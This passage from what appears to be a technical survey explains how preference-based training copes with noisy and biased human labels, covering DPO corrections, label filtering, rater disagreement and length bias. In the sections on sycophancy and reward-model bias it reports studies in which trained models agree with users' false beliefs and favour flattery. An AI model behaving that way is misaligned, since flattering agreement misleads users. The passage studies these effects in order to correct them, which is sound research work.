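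As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, most labels favor the better answer. But a learner that ignores the flips underestimates large gaps. At $\varepsilon = 10\%$ it infers 1.8 for a gap of 3, and 2.2 for a gap of 6. If A is better than B by 3 and B is better than C by 3, the learner infers a gap of 2.2 between A and C, but the two smaller gaps it infers add up to 3.6, so no single reward function fits all three pairs.

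### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, it starts from the usual RLHF objective, the reward $r$ minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best model for this objective answers prompt $x$ with $y$ with probability

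$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If we solve for $r$ and subtract the rewards of two answers, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$g = \tau\left[\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right]$$

The language model's own probabilities therefore define a reward gap. DPO adjusts them to minimise the average of $-\log\sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the gap in favour of the answer that the label prefers. At $\tau = 0.1$, a gap of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of A against B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. (Papers on DPO usually write $\beta$ for $\tau$, but it has nothing to do with the rationality coefficient.)

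### A loss that cancels the flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss whose average over the flips equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Write $L(g) = -\log\sigma(g)$ for the loss on a label and $L(-g)$ for the loss on its reverse, and try the combination $a\,L(g) + b\,L(-g)$. If the clean label favours A by $g$, the average over flips is

$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)a + \varepsilon b\right] L(g) + \left[\varepsilon a + (1-\varepsilon) b\right] L(-g)$$

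To recover the clean loss, the first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0. Solving for $a$ and $b$ gives the corrected loss:

$$\hat L(g) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(g) - \varepsilon\,L(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(g) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,g$$

The last step uses $L(-g) = L(g) + g$. It shows that the correction pushes the model harder towards every label, including the wrong ones. Because right labels outnumber wrong ones, the extra push favours the right answers overall and makes up for how much the wrong labels weaken the push towards them.

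An earlier remedy, conservative DPO, uses the loss $L(g) + \varepsilon g$, which favors a smaller gap $g$. Suppose A is so much better than B that only a flip can produce a label for B, and 10% of labels flip. Ordinary DPO then underestimates the gap at 2.2, and conservative DPO makes the error worse by giving 1.5.

Another option is to maximise the likelihood under the constant-flip formula. With the right $\varepsilon$ and enough data, this recovers the same gap as the clean loss, because the formula describes the labels correctly. The average of this loss does differ from the clean loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object. The constant-flip likelihood is also much less sensitive to outliers. When a label contradicts a gap of 6, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards the label with a strength of about 1, the corrected loss (at $\varepsilon = 10\%$) with 1.12, and the constant-flip likelihood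 with only 0.02.

Chowdhury and colleagues prove that flipping comparison labels at a rate $\varepsilon$ multiplies their bound on the estimation error by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so the number of comparisons needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Compared with training on labels without flips, this is 1.6 times as many comparisons at a flip rate of 10% and 25 times as many at 40%. The simplest version of the proof assumes that the model's log-probabilities are linear in known features, that the original model's answers cover those features well, and that the learner knows $\varepsilon$.

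In their main experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive continuations of film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward before flipping 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, as high as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. When they trained a separate reward model instead, the corrected loss scored 0.94, the conservative one 0.87 and the ordinary one 0.78. These tests suit the method because the flips were random and the researchers knew their rate.

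They also tested the method on real dialogue data from Anthropic, whose error rate is unknown. Of the four assumed error rates they tried, from 10% to 40%, 10% worked best. With Llama 2 7B as the model and GPT-4 as the judge, the method improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

### When the assumed flip rate is wrong

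Suppose a share $q$ of the labels for a pair favour A, and the learner assumes a flip rate of $\hat\varepsilon$. The corrected loss then leads to the gap at which

$$\sigma(g) = \frac{q - \hat\varepsilon}{1 - 2\hat\varepsilon}$$

If the true flip rate is 10%, the learner infers these gaps:

| Assumed flip rate | True gap 1 | True gap 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.78 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 20% | 1.4 | No limit |
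| 30% | 3.2 | No limit |

"No limit" means that the fraction exceeds one, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. For a true gap of 3, this happens at an assumed rate of 14%. It also happens at any positive $\hat\varepsilon$ when a pair has only one label, as is common in language-model data, because $q$ is then 1. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their proofs by limiting the size of the model's parameters. In practice, similar answers share parameters, and training stops after a limited number of steps.

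A wrong $\hat\varepsilon$ below one half doesn't reverse the order of a pair, but DPO turns larger gaps into larger departures from the original model. Assuming too much noise is therefore more dangerous than assuming too little, whereas the opposite was true for $\beta$.

### How many flips can training tolerate?

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and similar methods without any correction for noise. Their theorem covers a simplified task with two groups of prompts, where raters prefer one fixed reply for the first group and a different fixed reply for the second. The language model represents each prompt as an embedding, a list of $d$ numbers, and each group's embeddings cluster around their own direction. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are.

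The theorem requires a wide enough angle between the two directions, at least 25 comparisons, at least 64 dimensions and a limited number of training steps. If the flip rate also satisfies

$$\varepsilon \le \frac12 - k\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

for $N$ comparisons and some constant $k$, then with high probability the share of new comparisons that the model gets wrong is at most

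$$c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

for another constant $c$. The second formula doesn't contain $\varepsilon$, so flips do hardly any harm until they approach the limit. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is about $10^{-15}$ at $\gamma = 1$, but 0.47 at $\gamma = 1/8$, where the theorem guarantees very little. For loose clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, so a flip rate of 40% takes about 16 times as many as a rate of 10%.

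Im and Li tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with statements that either express a certain attitude or don't. They flipped between 0% and 50% of the labels. Accuracy withstood a higher flip rate for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the average embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were 5.1 apart. A smaller Llama model separated the groups less well and was less robust. The results were similar when they lowered $\beta$ instead of flipping labels.

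They suggest measuring this separation before training. If it is poor, they recommend a robust loss such as the one in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which trains against the worst case among datasets close to the real one. But the measurement depends on the labels. Random flips shrink the distance between two equally large groups by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, while errors that follow a feature can increase it and make the data look safer to train on than they are.

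### Simulated teachers with five faults

To test whether a method copes with mistakes, researchers need to know the true reward, so they often replace the person with a program. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built *B-Pref*, a benchmark of such simulated teachers, which compare short clips of a robot's behaviour. Each teacher departs from perfect choice in one way.

| Teacher | How it answers |
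|---|---|
| Random | By the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Picks the better clip, but 10% of labels flip |
| Short-sighted | Gives more weight to the end of the clip, so a step ten before the end counts for 35% |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn too little reward |
| Indifferent | Reports a tie if the clips earn nearly the same |

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with teachers that answered perfectly, skipped questions or declared ties, and often did badly with teachers that answered randomly or made mistakes. On the four-legged robot, skipped questions and ties were more useful than perfect answers to every question. Label smoothing, the idea behind conservative DPO, did not help with wrong labels.

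Only the short-sighted teacher makes systematic errors, and none of the teachers is a model of a real person. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that existing methods did better with scripted teachers than with people on some easy tasks, and warns that tests with scripted teachers can mislead. Such tests remain common; for example, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use a mix of all five faults to alter 16% or 28% of their labels.

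### Filtering out surprising labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed the filter in *RIME* for the mistaken teacher because it did the most damage, and they expected a solution to the hardest case to also work for easier ones. If the current reward model gives a label the probability $p$, the label's surprise is $-\ln p$. RIME trains on labels with low surprise, discards those with higher surprise, and reverses those with the highest surprise before training on them.

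The threshold for keeping a label comes from a short argument. Suppose the surprise of every correct label is at most $\rho$, so the model gives it a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. If the label flips, its probability is at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, and its surprise is at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

At $\rho = 0.1$, correct labels have a surprise of at most 0.1 and wrong ones at least 2.35, so they are easy to separate. Cheng and colleagues loosen the threshold, especially early in training, because the robot's behaviour keeps changing and that alone can make new clips surprising.

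The argument assumes that the reward model learns the correct pattern first, and Cheng and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. The argument also assumes that correct labels are never close calls. If a person finds two clips equally good, either label has a surprise of 0.69.

Early errors can accumulate, because the model that selects labels is trained on the labels it selected earlier. RIME therefore pretrains the reward model to predict how unfamiliar a state is. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) instead trains three reward models, each of which selects the pairs whose labels best match its predictions and passes them to the others for training. It also adds one to three expert demonstrations, and reports success rates of up to 90% on robot-arm tasks with 40% noise. The demonstrations probably matter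 a lot, because they provide evidence independent of the labels.

### Noise that depends on the clips

In these tests, every label had the same chance of being wrong. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) made that chance depend on the two clips being compared. They tested RIME on three simulated walking and running robots, with robot-arm tasks in an appendix. The table gives the average total reward per episode when 30% of the labels were wrong.

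| Labels reversed | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Similar movements, as judged by a neural network | 663 | 369 | 230 |
| Large difference in torque | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| Near-equal scores from the reward model | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Hybrid: similar movements and near-equal scores | 369 | 295 | 156 |
| Hybrid: similar by neural network and near-equal scores | 267 | 433 | 150 |
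| Hybrid: large torque difference and near-equal scores | 338 | 403 | 130 |

Every kind of feature-dependent noise did more harm than random flips on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, but most kinds did less harm on Walker. Across the three robots and four noise rates, a hybrid gave the lowest average in 10 of 12 cases. Many of the differences could be due to chance, since each setting had five runs and the standard deviations were roughly 50 to 230. The researchers also varied the torque hybrid's mixture between settings, which may have made the hybrid look worse than a fixed mixture would.

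In a comparison with three methods that have no filter, RIME came first in 6% of cases on HalfCheetah, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. A method picked at random from the four would come first 25% of the time, so the filter was clearly not worth using on HalfCheetah, but RIME did better than chance on the other two robots.

Some feature-dependent errors do little harm. When a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared images of a pole balanced on a cart, 46% of its labels were wrong. The learner trained on those labels scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was flipped at random. Most of the wrong labels were for pairs of nearly identical images, where choosing the worse one matters little, and the Boltzmann model predicts errors on such close comparisons. On a harder football task, Qwen2.5-VL 7B's labels were no better than guesses, and the robot learned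 nothing useful.

### How a mistake stops being surprising

Suppose a teacher should always pick the faster of two running robots but mistakes jerky movement for speed. In 30% of pairs, the slower robot is jerkier, and she picks it. In the other 70%, both robots are equally jerky, and she picks the faster one. A reward model that values speed and puts twice as much weight on jerkiness predicts all her labels. As training makes the model more confident, the probability it gives to each label, right or wrong, approaches 1, so a filter that removes improbable labels keeps them all.

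If the same 30% of labels were wrong at random, no such reward would exist. A model that gave the faster robot a 70% chance of being preferred would assign a surprise of 1.2 to wrong labels and 0.36 to right ones, and the filter could use this difference to identify the wrong labels.

Filtering can even make the consistent mistake worse. If a more careful teacher later labels some of the jerky pairs correctly, her labels will contradict the model's predictions. RIME may then discard these correct labels, or reverse them and train on the reversed versions.

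A wrong label can also pass the filter when the reward model scores the two clips equally, because the right and wrong labels then both have a surprise of 0.69. Li and colleagues' near-equal noise targets such pairs, which change as the model changes. They also tried an adversarial version that flipped the labels that would have the lowest surprise after flipping. It did great harm on Quadruped at 30% noise, but on Walker it did less harm than random flips at every noise rate. Low surprise therefore makes a wrong label more likely to pass the filter, but it doesn't determine how much damage the label does.

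The study only partly tests the jerky-movement case. Li and colleagues assume that swapping the two clips doesn't change the chance that a label is flipped, so the errors don't consistently favour the clip with more of some feature. The errors resemble a preference about a feature only where that feature happens to rise or fall with the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest that torque noise was sometimes easy to filter because the wrong labels were concentrated in recognisable pairs.

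### Checking the labels

The corrected loss assumes that each label flips independently, at a known rate below one half, regardless of what the answers contain. RIME doesn't need the exact rate, but it assumes that the model fits the correct labels before the wrong ones. A practitioner cannot confirm either assumption from the training labels alone, and so needs a sample of comparisons that careful reviewers have relabelled.

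Pairs with an obvious right answer are a good place to start. If 10% of those labels are wrong, the constant-flip model is plausible and 10% is a reasonable estimate of $\varepsilon$. If errors occur only on close calls, a lower $\beta$ describes them better, and the corrected loss will exaggerate the gaps. Asking the same raters the same question twice is again a useful check. With independent flips at 10%, a rater's two answers to an obvious question will disagree 18% of the time.

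The next step is to compare error rates between groups of pairs, such as those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter. If labels are flipped at a constant rate, both groups will have the same error rate, apart from chance variation. About 200 relabelled pairs in each group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%. The same comparison is worth making for labels a filter discards. If reviewers find that many of the discarded labels were right, and most of these favoured the shorter answer, the reward model has probably learned to prefer length.

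Accuracy on held-out labels from the same raters is a poor substitute for true accuracy. If every label is flipped with the same probability $\varepsilon$, a model with true accuracy $a$ scores $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$. The best model still scores highest, so it is reasonable to choose $\varepsilon$ by cross-validation, as Chowdhury and colleagues do. But with the teacher who mistakes jerkiness for speed, the model that makes the same mistake scores 100% and the correct one scores 70%. The reviewers therefore have to judge the models by something she didn't use, such as the robots' measured speed.

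## Rater bias and disagreement in language-model training

Language-model developers seldom have correct answers to check their raters against, so they usually measure how often raters agree. Casper and colleagues report that raters in early RLHF projects agreed with one another or with the researchers 63% to 77% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method for generating preference data, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons, and language models acting as raters agreed with one another on more than 90%.

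Raters don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of chatbot answers and judged some of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, though the sample is too small to confirm that difference. The overall rate is within the range of agreement that early projects found between different people, so much of the disagreement between raters may come from individuals changing their minds.

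### Three causes of one agreement rate

Suppose two raters agree on 70% of comparisons. Any of these causes would produce that figure:

| Cause | Two raters agree | One rater repeats her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair is clear, but raters answer at random 37% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| 40% of pairs are clear, and the rest are toss-ups | 70% | 70% |
| Raters make no mistakes, but 82% want short answers and 18% want long ones | 70% | 100% |

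A single Bradley–Terry model treats the disagreement as chance in all three cases. In the first and third, 82% of the labels favour the same side, so the fitted reward gap at $\beta = 1$ is 1.5. In the first case, that gap understates how much better the preferred answer is. In the third, no single gap describes the raters, and a system that maximises the learned reward will give short answers to everyone.

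Differences in taste are common in real data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets and found that raters often differed over the length and organisation of answers and whether the model should have refused the request. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that raters divided almost evenly among all the available responses to some open-ended questions, and that reward models matched human ratings less well where people disagreed. In early experiments for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues, such as text format.

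High agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checks on agreement can't remove. Language models that agree 90% of the time could also share a bias.

### An answer worth 1 and an answer worth 10

Casper and colleagues give an example in which a rater's mistakes reverse the ranking of two answers. The rater always sees that answer A is worth 1. Answer B is worth 10, but she recognises its value only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it is worth nothing. She therefore picks A in 60% of comparisons, although she values B at $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ on average.

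At $\beta = 1$, the Bradley–Terry model gives A an estimated advantage over B of $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41. The labels would be the same if B were worth 1,000.

They would also be the same if 40% of raters valued B at 10, 60% valued it at 0, and nobody made a mistake. Which answer is better would then depend on how we weigh a large benefit to some people against a small loss to the others.

The rater could instead give each answer a score. The average scores would be 1 and 4, which puts B first. But Casper and colleagues warn that people find it hard to put numbers on quality, that they agree with one another less when scoring answers than when comparing them, and that the order of the examples affects the scores.

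### Hidden context and the Borda count

Both versions of the example involve hidden context, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) define in *Distributional Preference Learning* as information that affects a label but doesn't reach the reward model. The hidden context is whether the rater noticed B's value in the first version, and which group she belongs to in the second. Hidden context can also be the instructions she was following.

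Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$, averaged over the hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and every pair equally common, the Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers in a set $\mathcal{A}$ by their Borda count:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The best-fitting model predicts each answer's average win rate correctly, and the predicted rate rises with the answer's reward. Ranking answers by reward therefore ranks them by average win rate. This dependence on average win rate also made rewards sensitive to near-copies.

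If the hidden context adds an independent random amount, drawn from the same distribution, to the value of each answer, then under a mild further condition the learned order matches the order of the average values. Ordinary noise fits this description, but the rater's mistakes don't, because they affect only B.

The ranking of replies can be wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose a chatbot can reply with a joke, a plain answer or a curt one. 51% of raters value the joke at 10, and the rest value it at 0. Everyone values the plain answer at 2 and the curt one at 1.

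| Reply | Average value | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Joke | 5.1 | 51% |
| Plain | 2 | 74.5% |
| Curt | 1 | 24.5% |

The joke has the highest average value and beats each of the others by a majority, but the reward model ranks the plain answer first. The Borda count uses only how each rater ranks the answers, so a value of 10 counts no more than a value of 3 would at the same rank.

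Raters can also exploit the rule. If everyone who likes the joke pretended to prefer the curt answer to the plain one, the plain answer's average win rate would fall to 49% and the joke would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone. The example with A and B shows why. If B were worth 2 when the rater recognised its value, it would average 0.8 and A would be better on average, but her choices would not change, and she would still pick A 60% of the time. They add that giving extreme values less weight isn't always a fault, since a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous.

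### Learning a distribution of rewards

Their proposal, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version the reward model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

One version is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each answer. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values. In both, a wide spread suggests that something missing from the model's input affects how people judge the answer.

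The researchers tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged about half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model had no information about which standard applied to which pair. In the version of the method that used means and standard deviations, the answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower figure for the combined data shows that the method detected the conflict between the two standards.

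The researchers then used the spread to deal with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. The version with a fixed list of values did worse, at 32.1%, when they scored answers by average reward. The rate fell to 13.4% when they instead scored each answer by the first percentile of its distribution. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

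This cautious scoring suits a case where the low values are warnings, but it would wrongly choose A over B, since A's first percentile is 1 and B's is 0. The version with means and standard deviations also ranks A first, because under a normal distribution the answer that wins most comparisons always has the higher mean. A wide spread is therefore a reason to look at an answer more closely, but it doesn't show whether raters overlooked something or value different things.

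### Longer answers and answers that agree

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest tendency for people to choose the longer of two answers. A simple correlation doesn't show whether people prefer length itself, since longer answers may also be better.

The strongest recent test of length bias is in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising lawyers compared pieces of legal work that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The better piece was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced each weaker piece with a version that was longer than the better piece by about as many words as the old one had been shorter. The lawyers' preference for the better piece fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

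If reversing the length changed nothing else, the Boltzmann model can estimate the effects of both quality and length. The log-odds were 0.86 before the change and −0.25 after it. At $\beta = 1$, the lawyers therefore valued the difference in quality at about 0.30 and being the longer piece at about 0.56. However, Yang and colleagues caution that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis. The experiment shows that length, or something that comes with it, can outweigh the intended difference in quality, but it does not show that the lawyers were mistaken.

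Raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the user, which makes models sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues that found this preference even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. A rater may like a supportive answer without sharing the user's belief, or she may share the belief and think the answer is correct. If the second reason matters, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They leave this as a conjecture, but a developer could test it by having a second group of raters, who didn't write the prompts, rate the same answers.

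### Bias from the reward model

A reward model can also add a bias that its raters don't have. To separate the model's bias from the raters', Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers so that they had more of one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and were otherwise as similar as possible. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three judgements per pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

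On average, people slightly disliked these features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a strong reward model liked them (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, but the pattern differed between features:

- For lists, the disagreement was only about 15%. The raters behind the training data had themselves chosen the list in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer had one.
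- For jargon and vagueness, the disagreement was above 50%, so most of the preference came from the reward models.
- For flattery, the reward models chose the flattering answer about as often as people did overall. The general-purpose judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of this difference would remain even if the reward model had learned the raters' preferences perfectly. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. If jargon alone caused this, the correct Bradley–Terry gap between the two scores would be 0.18. A reward model with that gap scores the answer with jargon higher in every otherwise equal pair, even though raters only slightly prefer it.

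Training has a similar effect on the language model. Suppose that 55% of the time, raters choose an answer that agrees with the user's mistake over one that corrects it. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2. If the penalty for departing from the original model has weight $\tau = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4. A model that originally agreed with 20% of such mistakes will then agree with 65%.

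Shapira and colleagues prove that the direction of this change depends on how reward and agreement vary together across the original model's answers. They also measured the reward gap directly, using prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

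They then sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward favoured endorsement and reduced it on the others. These results show that optimisation follows the reward model's bias, but not how much of that bias came from the raters, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer could also fail to reward a correction.

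### Lowering β for suspect labels

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Tiffany Horter and colleagues propose giving each label its own $\beta$. A language model acting as a judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's $\beta$ is then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

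where $\theta$ is the probability at which $\beta$ falls to one half and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $k = 30$ and $\theta = 0.4$, the values for the larger of their two datasets, a label with $D = 0.3$ gets a $\beta$ of 0.95 and one with $D = 0.5$ gets 0.05.

The judge has to assess the chosen answer, not just the question. In the Linda problem, for example, people read about a politically active woman and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many pick the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. A rater who picks the first has answered correctly, so her label should keep its full weight. When the researchers scored only the question, the method gave no benefit.

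The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 questions about eight biases, with 21 questions reserved for testing. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between the correct answer and the one a biased person would give. They simulated the human raters by creating three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer to each question. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model.

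On CogBias, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training. The table shows its accuracy after training on different mixtures of labels.

| Biased labels per correct label | Fixed $\beta$ of 1 | Adjusted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When there were three biased labels per correct one, other fixed values and random values of $\beta$ did no better than a fixed value of 1. On BRU, the adjusted model scored 49.2%, while the alternatives scored about 10%. The adjusted model beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with 21 test questions this difference could be chance. A second language model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, hardly changed. The model trained on BRU also scored somewhat higher than the untrained one on CogBias questions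 about anchoring (44.3% against 37.7%).

The judge adds information that the labels don't contain. On BRU, it identified the more biased answer 98.0% of the time. On CogBias, a smaller judge did so 82.2% of the time, after the researchers used 20 annotated examples of each bias to find the types it systematically got wrong and reversed its scores on those. Accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed $\beta$ where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four biases on which the judge was close to chance.

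Since the judge could usually identify the wrong answer, training directly on its choices might have worked as well or better. The experiments compare the method with other values of $\beta$, so they don't show what the simulated raters' labels added.

Lowering $\beta$ weakens a biased label's effect but doesn't reverse it. Suppose we fit each question separately, and one question has three biased labels and one correct label. The reward model then ranks the answers correctly only if the correct label's $\beta$ is more than three times that of each biased label. Values of 0.95 for the correct label and 0.05 for each biased label easily meet this condition. If every rater gives a biased label, the reward model still learns to favour the wrong answer, only more slowly.

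The adjusted $\beta$ also depends on which answer the rater picks, so it is no longer a property of the rater. As a result, the formula's probabilities for her two possible choices don't add up to one. It is better to think of the adjusted $\beta$ as a way of weighting labels.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrules people's stated choices. They reply that the method is only for cases where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. That is a reasonable defence for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer. It is weaker for a rater who prefers long answers, because the model would have to determine whether her preference is a mistake.

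### Modelling a bias and inverting it

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes two general ways to deal with rater bias: avoid situations in which it is extreme, or model it and invert the model. Inversion can use existing labels and, unlike lowering $\beta$, can reverse a wrong conclusion.

Shapira and colleagues work out such a correction for sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief:

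$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \tau \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the original model's endorsing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. In the earlier example the penalty would be 0.2, which cancels the gap and keeps the rate of agreement at 20%. Of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the penalized one is closest to the policy that ordinary training would produce. The penalty doesn't reduce sycophancy below its original level, and it needs a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them. The model may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

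Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected their reward models with extra training pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness and jargon, where the models had added most of the bias, but rose for lists and flattery, where they had already matched people's overall rates. This suggests first measuring how strongly people prefer a feature, then correcting only the model's preference beyond that level.

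Even correcting for length requires deciding what people really want. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) removes the effect of length from the reward, but does not settle whether people's true preferences depend on length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two corrections for length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted longer answers. It also argues that correcting one bias can lead training to exploit others instead, and that sycophancy and a confident tone are the most likely substitutes for length.

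### Helping raters judge better

The other approach is to prevent raters' mistakes from becoming labels. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) argues for this on the ground that errors people make under time pressure end up in the trained system. The DeepMind plan gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long. Checking it all would take a lawyer a very long time, but if a second AI system points to a suspicious clause, the lawyer only has to judge a few lines. Debate is a method in which two AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers and a person decides between them.

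Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a simpler form of help on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, which raters marked as accurate or inaccurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. The researchers used the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of raters for the other 280 sentences, where people were more accurate than the AI. This raised accuracy to 89.3%. When raters could also see the AI's search results and evidence, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

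Raters who saw the AI's explanation, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence relied too much on the AI. As raters gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

Results for debate are mixed. The DeepMind plan cites several experiments in which debate did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and one in which training the debaters raised it by about 4%. The plan still favours debate over accepting flawed labels and hoping that the system generalises well from them, on the grounds that improving human judgement seems more promising than controlling generalisation.

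Improving raters' judgement avoids the need to separate error from preference afterwards. In the example with A and B, a rater who always notices B's value always picks B. The fact-checking study had correct answers to measure progress against, but for questions of taste, researchers can't easily tell whether an assistant has helped a rater see what she values or persuaded her to value something else. Real differences between raters also remain even when their judgement improves.

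### Preference models without a reward

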